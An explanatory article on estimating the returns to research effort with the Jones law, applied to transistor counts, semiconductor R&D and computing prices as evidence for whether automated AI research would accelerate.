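# Estimating the returns to AI software research from chips, other hardware and algorithms

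## What a return to cumulative research effort is and how it is estimated

In the economics of innovation, returns to R&D measure how much a technology improves as the research behind it accumulates. They are usually expressed as an exponent, r, which is the number of times the technology's efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency is how much of a given result the technology delivers per unit of resource, such as the playing strength a chess program reaches per second of computing time. Research effort is the input to R&D in a given period. Economists measure it by the number of researchers, by R&D spending divided by researchers' wages, or, where neither is on record, by a cruder proxy such as the number of people who published papers on the subject. Cumulative effort is the sum of that effort up to a given date. If cumulative effort must quadruple for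 efficiency to double once, r is 0.5. If efficiency doubles three times while cumulative effort doubles once, r is 3.

People who forecast AI want to know this exponent because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. Better AI software therefore adds to the labour available for improving it further, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how fast improvements get harder to find. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would progress if a million AIs, each better than the best human AI researchers, worked on it. They think the existing answers rest on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

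Direct evidence is thin. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, fitted a model to recent AI progress and estimated r for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Automated AI research would dwindle at the bottom of that range and accelerate sharply at the top. Most of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate of AI efficiency, for which published estimates differ by a factor of about ten. Forecasters therefore look to technologies with longer or more detailed records, such as transistors, solar panels and chess engines, and hope that AI software follows the same law with a similar exponent.

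### The Jones law

The law in question goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Others have since applied it to computing hardware, farming and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of the ways to fit it, write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency (A). On the right, I is the research effort at that moment, and θ is a constant that sets the scale and makes the units match. β measures how quickly further proportional gains get harder as efficiency rises. At β = 1, a team that used to raise efficiency by 10% a year manages only 5% a year once efficiency has doubled. λ measures how much progress speeds up when more effort is applied at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress;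 at λ = 0.75, progress is only about 1.7 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the β effect "fishing out" and the λ effect "stepping on toes".

The equation has an exact solution. Multiply both sides by A^β, then integrate from one date to another:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I(t)^λ dt

Efficiency raised to the power β, or A^β, therefore grows by an amount proportional to the accumulated I^λ, which Tadepalli describes as cumulative research net of duplication. When λ = 1, there is no duplication to subtract, and the accumulated I^λ is cumulative effort. If effort is counted from the beginning of the field, when efficiency was close to zero, A^β is proportional to cumulative effort, so A is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β. This power law is a straight line with slope r = 1/β when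 plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes.

For other values of λ, the slope is λ/β if effort grows exponentially, because accumulated I^λ then grows λ times as fast as cumulative effort. This gives the general formula r = λ/β. If effort grows unevenly and λ is not 1, "doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort" only approximates r. Quite different pairs of λ and β can give the same r. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which makes r about 0.31, and λ = 1 with β = 3.2 would give the same value.

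### The threshold at r = 1

When humans do the research, r only describes a field's returns to research effort. When AI systems do the research that improves them, r also determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose AI systems carry out all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, and let their efficiency, A, be the hours of human-equivalent research they deliver per unit of computing. Research effort is then the stock of computing power multiplied by A, as in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Under the Jones law, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Each gain in efficiency therefore raises the growth rate if λ exceeds β, so that r is above 1, and lowers it if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially for as long as these conditions last.

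When λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Each doubling therefore takes 35% longer than the last at r = 0.7 and 37% less time at r = 3. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies the formula to a first doubling that takes one month. At r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but AI still becomes about thirty times as efficient in a bit under a year. At r = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and if r never changed, the whole infinite series of doublings would take 81 days.

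Eth and Davidson also give a simplified example without exponents. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two systems need three months to write the next six papers, four systems need four and a half months for the eighteen after that, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many, two systems write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four systems write the following four and a half in just over a month. The doublings then come faster and faster, converging on a date eight months after the start. The threshold between slowing and accelerating progress is a twofold rise in papers per doubling, because the number of systems also doubles each time. A threefold rise corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and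 a 1.5-fold rise to about 1.71.

Whether growth in a field speeds up depends only on the ratio λ/β, but the pace depends on both numbers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Keeping the same ratio, about 1.39, but setting λ to 1 would give 82%. A λ of 1.40 is odd, since duplication can only push λ below 1, and it suggests that the data constrain λ rather loosely.

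The letter r has different meanings in these papers. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the power to which A is raised once AI does the research, whereas other papers use it for the returns to R&D. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but away from it they are equal only if β = 1. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the returns to R&D are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

The threshold marks only where progress begins to accelerate. Taken literally, the Jones law also implies that efficiency becomes infinite on a finite date if r is above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and he attributes the result partly to the use of continuous equations. Real feedback happens in rounds, because an AI system has to help design its successor, which someone then has to train. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and efficiency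 can grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually drop below 1 because computation has physical limits, though nobody knows how far off they are.

The simple model also leaves out hard-to-automate tasks. When Tadepalli added them, he found that an r above 1 for efficiency is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep them from slowing progress. The model also doesn't account separately for the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which would stay fixed while the number of AI researchers grew.

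### Dividing one growth rate by another

The quickest way to a value of r needs two numbers. Suppose efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A and effort at a steady rate g_I. The left side of the Jones law is then constant, so the right side has to be constant as well, which can only happen if A^β and I^λ grow at the same rate. That means β·g_A = λ·g_I, or

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

The growth-ratio estimate of r is a technology's rate of improvement divided by the growth rate of its research effort. If a technology improves by 30% a year while its research effort grows by 20% a year, r is 1.5.

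The derivation shows that the growth-ratio estimate is reliable only if both series have grown exponentially, and for long enough that cumulative effort grows at the same rate as annual effort. The formula can then use annual effort even though r is defined in terms of cumulative effort. Otherwise, the results can be very different. Suppose a field has accumulated five years' worth of research at its current staff size, which then stays constant for ten years. Cumulative effort triples from 5 to 15, which is 1.58 doublings. If efficiency doubles twice in that time, r is about 1.3 with λ = 1, but the growth-ratio estimate is undefined because annual effort has not grown and the formula divides by zero.

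Erdil and colleagues prove that the ratio also works reasonably well when effort keeps rising and λ is large, because the most recent and largest efforts then dominate the sum. When λ is small, the ratio can be very inaccurate. For the chess engine Stockfish, it is almost three times as high as the estimate from a proper fit to the same data. They recommend the ratio for rough calculations and order-of-magnitude estimates.

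Researchers can also estimate the return in three other ways. Linear regression fits the logarithm of the growth rate to the logarithms of efficiency and effort, which requires frequent data and an efficiency series that never falls. Maximum likelihood adds random noise to the Jones law and picks the parameters that make the observed series most probable. It works best when data are plentiful and the assumed noise is realistic. Bayesian updating starts with a broad range of values for λ and β and narrows it using whatever observations exist, even a single one, but it provides no way to check whether the law fits at all.

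Most technologies have too little data to fit the law properly. It has three unknowns, θ, β and λ, so fitting it takes at least four measurements of efficiency, and more if the measurements are noisy. A longer record does not always help. If efficiency and effort both grow exponentially, their logarithms move together and the data determine only the ratio λ/β. When the two logarithms have correlation ρ, the effective number of observations for separating β from λ shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, 100 data points separate the two only as well as 19 uncorrelated ones would. The growth-ratio estimate is therefore most reliable under exponential growth, the same condition that makes β and λ hard to estimate separately.

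Erdil and colleagues suggest that before anyone relies on a measure of research effort, the data should at least rule out λ = 0, the case in which effort has no influence on progress. They report that often no available measure meets this standard. An estimate of r in such a field depends on a prior belief that research drives progress, which may be sensible but has not been tested against the data.

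### The stock of earlier research

The toy example with the papers implicitly assumes that some papers were written before it begins. For the cumulative total to triple with every doubling of efficiency, there must have been one earlier paper, so that the total runs 1, 3, 9, 27. In the 1.5-fold case there must have been four (4, 6, 9, 13.5). With a different number of earlier papers, the first few doublings would give a different r, even if everything that happens in the example stayed the same.

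Real data sets have the same problem in a worse form, since they usually begin long after the research did. Suppose a record covers ten years, in which annual effort grows at a continuous rate of 10% from a starting level of 1, and efficiency grows at 20%. Over the decade the field puts in 17.2 units of effort and efficiency doubles 2.9 times. To turn this into r the analyst has to know how often cumulative effort doubled, and that depends on how much had accumulated before the record starts:

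| Effort before the record starts | Total after ten years | Doublings of cumulative effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 27.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 67.2 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

Every row uses the same ten years of data, but the field is just below the threshold with an earlier stock of 2 and far above it with a stock of 10. The growth-ratio estimate also implicitly assumes an earlier stock. It gives 20/10 = 2, the answer for a stock of exactly 10, which is the total that would have built up if effort had always grown at 10% a year. That may be about right for an old field with a steady history. But if a burst of interest created the field a few years before the record begins, the true stock is smaller and the ratio overstates r.

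Year-by-year data can help to choose between the rows if the noise is small. With λ = 1, the growth rate of efficiency equals r times current effort divided by cumulative effort. A stock of 2 with an r of 0.9 therefore implies growth that starts at 44% a year and falls to 13% by the end of the decade, while a stock of 10 with an r of 2 implies constant growth of 20% a year. Two endpoints are not enough to distinguish these cases, and they are the only data available for several of the technologies that forecasters use.

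The size of the stock depends on how broadly the analyst defines the field. In computer chess, an example from Erdil and colleagues, effort could mean the work of people who develop the leading engines or of everyone in the world who researches game-playing programs. A narrow count of a young field starts from a low base and grows much faster than a broad one, which lowers the estimate of r. Chan and colleagues point out that the error disappears only if effort in the excluded neighbouring fields grows at the same rate as the effort counted. Sometimes no definition of the field is defensible. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases but gave up, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it and they did not know how to construct a research series that covered them.

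### The unit of output

The choice of efficiency measure matters just as much. If A doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative effort, then A² doubles 2r times, and in general, using A^k in place of A multiplies r by k. For example, if the circuit lines on a chip become half as wide, twice as many lines fit along an edge and four times as many components fit on the surface. That is one doubling in lines per millimetre and two in components per square millimetre, so the second measure gives twice the r for the same research.

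Neither engineer is wrong, because the level of a technology, as Tadepalli puts it, "has no natural units". Data can fix an exponent like β only relative to the scale on which the technology is measured. The threshold of 1 applies on a scale where doubling A doubles the research labour that AI can supply. If the data record the square of that quantity, the line between acceleration and slowdown moves from 1 to 2. An exponent from another technology can therefore describe that technology well, but it can't be compared with the threshold until someone explains which power of the technology's output must double for AI labour to double.

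Erdil and colleagues suggest using a measure that eventually grows exponentially when effort grows exponentially, because the Jones law suits such measures. This rule can decide between a quantity X, its logarithm and its exponential. For example, a rating that rises by a fixed number of points with each doubling of computing time is a logarithm, so it belongs in the law only after being exponentiated. But the rule can't distinguish X from X², because if X grows exponentially, so does X².

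How to measure A for AI software is unsettled. As Epoch AI stresses, the model behind the threshold concerns runtime efficiency, the amount of work a finished system does per unit of computing. Much of the data concerns training efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Higher training efficiency allows a developer to train a more capable system, but does not by itself let the same computers run more AI researchers. To apply the threshold to these data, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Forethought instead counts a gain in capability as one doubling of software if it raises the AI systems' cognitive output by as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition puts A on the right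 scale, but no one has an instrument for measuring cognitive output.

### Why expect a power law

This method is useful only if efficiency and cumulative effort are related by a power law. The case for a power law in an appendix to the Forethought report starts from two observations. First, researchers find the easy ideas first, so a steady supply of new ideas takes more and more work. Second, ideas tend to improve a technology by a proportion. For example, a better algorithm makes a program twice as fast whether it took an hour or a second before. A steady supply of ideas therefore produces exponential growth in efficiency.

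This becomes a power law under an assumption about how hard the ideas are. Suppose a field has many independent problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, with about as many that take 100 to 200 hours to solve as take 1,000 to 2,000. Each doubling of cumulative effort then brings about the same number of new problems within reach. If that number is five, and each solution makes the technology 15% better, efficiency doubles and r is 1. If it is ten, efficiency quadruples and r is 2. The exponent depends on how many problems each doubling brings within reach and how much each solution improves the technology, so there is no reason for chess engines and solar panels to have the same exponent, and not much reason for either to share one with AI.

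The argument is reasonable, but it depends mostly on difficulties being evenly spread, and nobody has measured that spread directly. If there are fewer ideas at the hard end, r falls as the field advances, and an exponent estimated from the field's first decades overstates later returns. Forethought supplements the theory with experience curves, which show the unit cost of many products falling by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The pattern holds over several orders of magnitude for some technologies, but it concerns production rather than research, and economists often attribute it to workers and firms learning on the job. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this. They consider their formulation substantially more plausible than the main alternatives, but they also name it as one of the more likely places for a mistaken assumption that "could turn the analysis in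 this piece on its head".

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an alternative to the power law in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, with no fishing-out. Each doubling of the workforce then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. If AI systems are the researchers and their number is proportional to A, dA/dt becomes proportional to A·log(A), an equation that Ord examines. Its solution grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any steady percentage rate but still finite at every date. The equation has no r and no threshold. Over the modest range of research effort in the historical record, this curve and a power law can be hard to tell apart, but they diverge in the range that forecasters care about. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked Jones-type models against growth of a few percent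 a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would mean double-digit rates or higher.

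## Transistor counts and semiconductor research, 1971–2014

Computer chips are among the few technologies that have improved at double-digit rates for decades. Chips compute with tiny switches called transistors, and Moore's law is the observed pattern that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares this growth with the research that chip companies paid for between 1971 and 2014. Its data give an r of about 5, far above 1.

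They assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year, rather than estimating growth for each year, because the counts form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart from Wikipedia. This is a continuous rate, the natural logarithm of 2 divided by two years, and is equivalent to 41% compounded annually. Over 43 years it produces 21.5 doublings, or roughly a three-millionfold increase.

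To measure research input, they added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide, including Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments, Fairchild and National Semiconductor. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, rose 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year.

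The growth-ratio estimate is therefore 35/6.8, or about 5.1. It uses annual effort, which amounts to assuming that by 1971 the field had accumulated about 15 years' worth of research at that year's level. That seems high for an industry whose main invention, the integrated circuit, was little more than a decade old. If the stock was only five years' worth, cumulative effort rose about 50-fold and r falls to 3.8. But with λ = 1, the Jones law then implies that growth slowed from about 75% a year in 1971 to 26% in 2014, and the transistor counts don't show a slowdown anywhere near that large. If growth was steady, an r near 5 fits the record better.

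### Why the spending is divided by a wage

If a laboratory employs the same 100 researchers for thirty years while wages triple, its budget triples too. Measured in dollars, three times as much research would appear to produce no more progress. Adjusting for consumer prices removes only part of this error, because wages in a growing economy rise faster than prices. Dividing the budget by the wage corrects it fully, giving 100 researchers in every year.

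Bloom and colleagues had a more specific reason as well. They wanted to test a family of growth models, descended from the work of the economist Paul Romer, in which a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. When research consumes goods as well as labour, these models make the increase in technology proportional to spending, dA/dt = αR. Dividing by A, and both multiplying and dividing by the wage w, gives

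(1/A)(dA/dt) = (αw/A) · (R/w)

In these models, wages (w) keep pace with technology (A) in the long run, so w/A is constant, and a constant ratio of research spending to wages (R/w) should produce constant growth. If growth per unit of R/w falls, the models are wrong. Growth per dollar of research spending would fall even if the models were right, because wages rise.

As the OECD explains, the wage-deflated series is the number of scientists a budget could employ if all of it were spent on hiring, but real budgets also pay for equipment and materials. A chip company that buys an expensive machine for experiments therefore adds to its "researchers" without hiring anyone. An r estimated this way describes what happens when researchers and their equipment expand together, not how much progress more researchers would make with the same equipment.

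Using the average graduate wage could also make the estimate of r too low. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so average graduate pay would rise more slowly than the pay of a researcher of fixed ability, and the effort series would grow too fast. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of the graduate wage.

### Harder to find, with a high r

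Ideas for improving chips got much harder to find by the measure used in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which is compatible with an r of 5. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. Transistor counts grew at a constant rate while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold, by about 6.8% a year, and halved roughly every ten years. Had it stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have raised the growth of transistor counts from 35% to 630% a year.

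But r also depends on how far the technology advanced. Research productivity fell 18-fold while transistor counts doubled 21.5 times, so each doubling raised the research effort needed to maintain the same rate of progress by only about 14%. If r had been 1, each doubling would have raised it by 100%.

The 6.8% decline doesn't measure difficulty by itself. When growth is steady, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort rises, so a field that expands its research quickly will show a steep decline even if its diminishing returns are mild. Bloom and colleagues use this to explain why research productivity fell so rapidly in semiconductors even though the field's β of 0.2 is the smallest positive value among their cases. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell slightly more slowly, but their estimate of β is above 3. They suggest that companies were willing to keep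 expanding chip research as its productivity fell because chips are useful in so many industries.

These values of β assume λ = 1, meaning no loss from duplicated work. If λ were 0.75, research productivity adjusted for duplication would have fallen about 9-fold instead of 18-fold, and β would be 0.15, but the estimate of r would not change. Bloom and colleagues chose λ = 1 partly because weighting researchers by wages already counts weaker ones for less, and partly because economists don't agree on a value. Their chip data could not have determined λ, because effort and transistor counts both grew almost exponentially.

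### Which research counts

Much of chip companies' R&D has little to do with fitting more transistors on a processor. Intel also develops software, for example, and Samsung makes televisions. Bloom and colleagues therefore used US patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors, and recalculated the rise in research effort under several definitions.

The "narrow" count multiplies each company's R&D by a moving average of the share of its patents that are in the patent office's semiconductor class. Intel's share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so a dollar of its research counts for about a tenth as much in 2010 as in 1970. The "broad" count, which is the baseline, includes all the R&D of specialised semiconductor firms and applies the patent shares only to conglomerates such as IBM, RCA and Toshiba. Alternative counts give half weight to conglomerates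 and to newer firms that concentrate on memory chips or on chips for cars and televisions, since even their semiconductor patents may have little to do with processors.

Dividing 35% by the growth of effort under each definition gives these values of r:

| R&D included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth of effort per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, half weight for conglomerates and newer specialists | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 |
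| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad, half weight for conglomerates and newer specialists | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The half weights increase the measured growth because they reduce the starting level proportionally more than the final one. The half-weighted firms must have accounted for more than half of the research counted in 1971, and a smaller share by 2014, for the rise to go from 18-fold to 26-fold. Much early semiconductor work took place inside large electronics companies, and how much of it to count as research contributing to Moore's law is partly a matter of judgment.

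The Intel rows deserve little weight. Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of that year's semiconductor R&D, and the growth of its research since then reflects its rise within the industry as well as the growth of chip research overall. Its engineers could also use techniques and machines developed elsewhere. An r of 2.6 would be right only if Intel's laboratories had produced all the progress in transistor counts, or if the rest of the industry had expanded its research as fast as Intel did.

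Without those rows, r lies between 4.6 and 7.3. The range is fairly small given how much the counts differ, because r depends on the logarithm of the increase in effort. The narrow definition comes closest to the work that increases transistor counts, which is a reason to prefer the upper end. But patents are a poor guide to spending, because a new manufacturing process may cost billions and yield few patents, while a software group can file many at little cost. If a change in the law led companies to patent more software, the semiconductor share of their patents would fall even if they spent as much on chip research as before.

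The paper's estimate of growth in the number of researchers needed fell during 2017. An abstract reproduced that March on the blog Wit and Wisdom of an Engineer (2017) gave an increase of more than 75-fold since the early 1970s, while the September working paper gave an 18-fold increase. Over the same 43 years, a 75-fold rise would give an r of about 3.5.

### Transistors or productivity

Transistor counts are also only one way to measure the output of chip research. Bloom and colleagues describe their result in terms of chip density, but the data are transistor counts per chip, and a larger chip holds more transistors at the same density. On a chip of fixed size, measuring the same progress in circuit lines per millimetre instead of transistors lowers r to about 2.6.

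In the journal version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) added a measure of output called total factor productivity, the amount an industry produces from a given combination of labour, machinery and materials. Bui (2025), in a slide deck named after the article, lists the results for 1975 to 2011. Research productivity also fell by this measure, 5-fold using the narrow count and excluding equipment makers, and 13-fold using the broad count and including them.

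The estimate of r changes more. The article gives β as 0.2 for transistor counts and 0.4 for semiconductor productivity, so with λ = 1 the values of r are about 5 and 2.5. The industry's productivity grew much more slowly than transistor counts because a factory that prints twice as many transistors on each chip may need more expensive machines, whose cost lowers productivity but doesn't affect the count. Productivity is the better measure of how much research reduces the resources needed to make chips. Neither figure directly describes the price of a computation, which is what a buyer of computing power cares about.

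### The critique by Guzey and colleagues

The most detailed criticism of the input series is an essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They argue that four adjustments, none of them absurd, would turn the 18-fold rise in research effort into a 50% fall.

They begin with the narrow count, which reduces the increase in research effort from 18-fold to 8-fold. They then note that semiconductor research now also covers solar cells, sensors and many other devices. If the number of applications doubled, only half of the remaining research would concern processors, and the increase would fall to 4-fold. Next, they suppose that the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as the most talented people moved into software. They infer from long-term studies of mathematically gifted children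 that this could reduce the ideas produced per person by a factor of four, which would cancel the rest of the increase. Lastly, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies make their researchers half as productive, so the effort needed for each doubling of transistor counts would have halved.

The narrow count comes from the original paper, but Guzey and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed or extrapolated the numbers behind the other three steps to make a point. They consider it extremely unlikely that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant. Some of their complaints still have merit. In the 2014 data, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia account for about 102,000 effective researchers. All three design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them, so it's unclear how much they contributed to making transistors smaller. In a letter included in the essay, an engineer who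 had worked for two of the companies in the sample says that a fairly small group, including the equipment maker ASML and the manufacturer TSMC, drives transistor density. The engineer adds that much of the industry works on products such as power supplies and radio chips, which need different manufacturing processes.

Bloom and colleagues replied in an appendix to the essay, asking whether anyone really believes that the worldwide number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005. This defends their main claim well, since any substantial increase in effort means that research productivity fell. It is less useful for estimating r, which depends on the size of the increase. If relevant effort rose only 4-fold, r is about 11.

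The critique weakens the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, and it raises the estimate of r. If less research produced the same three-millionfold increase, the returns to that research must have been higher.

Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues assume each idea improves a chip by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year at the end of the period as at the beginning. Bloom and colleagues answer that ideas have no natural unit and that they were studying exponential growth. The dispute doesn't affect r, because r doesn't depend on the definition of an idea.

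### Falling researcher quality

There is some evidence for the concern about talent. Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing spending by a wage already corrects for weaker recruits, because a less able researcher earns less and therefore adds less to the effort series.

Dividing research spending by wages measures research effort only if pay is proportional to what researchers contribute, and Guzey and colleagues doubt that it is. In 1956, William Shockley, co-inventor of the transistor, earned the highest salary at Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory, and it was only five times the lowest. Guzey and colleagues imagine ten brilliant people who produce all the ideas behind Moore's law and then leave for Google. The industry replaces them with a thousand ordinary researchers, each paid a fifth as much. Spending on salaries rises 20-fold, and the wage-deflated series shows 20 times as much effort,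 although the field's capacity for research may have fallen.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, study the problem across the whole economy. In their model, workers choose whether to go into research according to their abilities, so a growing research sector draws in people less suited to the work. They combine the model with data on earnings by sector and conclude that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially. Much of the measured decline in research productivity would then come from the changing mix of researchers, and would end once research stopped growing as a share of the workforce. Erdil and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think wage deflation is not enough, because the newest recruit can be less productive than the average researcher.

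Ekerdt and Wu do not estimate the effect for semiconductors, but its direction is clear. If the average ability of chip researchers had halved between 1971 and 2014, effective effort would have risen 9-fold, and r would be 6.8. An estimate free of this effect would also suit automated research better, since copies of one AI system are all equally able.

### Research from other fields

Chipmakers also use ideas that they didn't pay for. A discovery in materials science may lead to a better transistor without its cost appearing in any semiconductor firm's budget. Bloom and colleagues point out that such spillovers make chip research look more productive and so can't explain why its productivity fell. According to Bui, Bloom and colleagues add in the journal version that unmeasured research would bias their conclusion only if it grew systematically more slowly than the research they measured.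 In a related study, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen found no evidence that R&D spillovers in general had shrunk over time, and spillovers seemed to grow during the boom of 1995 to 2004.

If outside contributions grew faster than the industry's own research, the estimate of r is too high, because total effort rose by more than the data show. If total effort grew 10% a year, for example, r would be 3.5.

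Better computers also contributed to progress in semiconductors. Chip factories depend on computers, and engineers use them to design each new generation of chips, so some of the growth in transistor counts came from earlier growth. Guzey and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues left gene sequencing out of their paper partly because cheaper computing had contributed to its progress and they didn't know how to combine the inputs. The R&D budgets include what companies spent on computers, but dividing that spending by a rising wage doesn't account for how much more computing each dollar bought. The r of 5.1 is calculated as if all the growth in transistor counts came from the research that the companies paid for.

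Missing research from the early years would instead bias the estimate of r downward. If the company records leave out a larger share of the research done in 1971 than in 2014, effort grew more slowly than 6.8% a year, and r is higher than 5.1. Bloom and colleagues included the early firms to limit this error but acknowledge that some may remain.

### The assumption of steady growth

Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew by 35% a year until 2014. They argue that any slowdown would only strengthen their finding, since even more research would then have produced even less growth. Bui summarises a similar argument they make about errors in the output measure. With effort growing at 5–7% a year, research productivity could have stayed constant only if the technology's growth rate had doubled every 10 to 15 years, and no plausible measurement error could hide such an acceleration.

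Again, this supports the direction of the trend more strongly than the value of r. If average growth were 30% instead of 35%, research productivity would still fall, but r would drop from 5.1 to 4.4. Steady growth in transistor counts can also hide changes in what the transistors do. Bloom and colleagues mention a recent shift in chip development from speed towards saving energy, and Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018) uses indexes of price, cost and quality instead of transistor counts.

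More recent work has challenged the broader claim about ideas. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used Census Bureau data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found a sharp rise in the percentage by which productivity increases when R&D increases by 1%. This percentage is close to the definition of r, so on its face the rise means the returns to research went up. They reconcile this finding with stagnant overall productivity by arguing that R&D now becomes obsolete faster, as competitors overtake one another's technology.

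Their result covers manufacturing in general, so it does not replace the estimate for chips. It also concerns the returns to companies that do research, which can differ from the returns to a field. A chipmaker that overtakes a rival may become much more productive even if the best chip on the market improves only slightly. The rows of the Moore's law series that cover the whole industry avoid this problem because they compare the industry's combined research with the progress of the technology itself.

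## The price of computing and of AI chips

Transistor counts don't measure the price of computing. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study of how fast AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it, estimates r from the amount of arithmetic that a dollar buys. Between 1970 and 2018, each doubling of cumulative hardware R&D halved the cost of computing about 7 times. An r of 7 means that one doubling of cumulative research makes computing over a hundred times cheaper. For graphics processing units (GPUs), which receive most spending on AI hardware, r was about 5 between 2006 and 2022.

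### How Davidson reached 7 and 5

Davidson measured efficiency in FLOP per dollar, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. For the long period, he took values for only three years, 1970, 2008 and 2018, from an earlier AI forecast by Ajeya Cotra. For GPUs, he used a trend from Epoch AI in which performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, a continuous growth rate of 28% a year.

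The research series comes from Bloom and colleagues. Davidson used their narrow count of semiconductor R&D, including equipment makers, and extended it beyond 2015 at its recent growth rate. He then adjusted the spending for inflation rather than for wages. Multiplying each of his growth rates by the number of years and dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 gives the number of doublings:

| Period | Growth of cumulative R&D per year | Growth of FLOP per dollar per year | Doublings of R&D | Doublings of FLOP per dollar | Davidson's r |
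|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 5.47 | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 4.66 | 33.4 | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 0.78 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| GPUs, 2006–2022 | 5.4% | 28% | 1.25 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

Over the full 48 years, cumulative R&D rose 44-fold and a dollar came to buy about 110 billion times as much computing.

Davidson says that cumulative R&D at first grew by about 10% a year. Since a stock's growth rate is the year's addition divided by the stock, this implies that he started with about ten years' worth of R&D at the 1970 level. If the true stock was five years' worth, r for 1970–2018 falls from 6.7 to 5.7, and if it was twenty, r rises to 8.2. The estimate for 2008–2018 barely changes, because by then much more research had been done since 1970 than before it.

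Adjusting research spending for inflation instead of wages makes r somewhat too low. If researchers' pay rose 1% a year faster than prices, research effort grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than real spending. That would raise the long-run estimate of r to about 7.7 and the GPU estimate to about 6.4.

The GPU estimate has a weaker basis than the long-run one. It uses the same 5.4% R&D growth as for 2008–2018, although it covers a period six years longer, and the R&D spending is for all chips, not only GPUs. Davidson nevertheless chose 5.2 as his central estimate of the current r. He describes the numbers in that part of his report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

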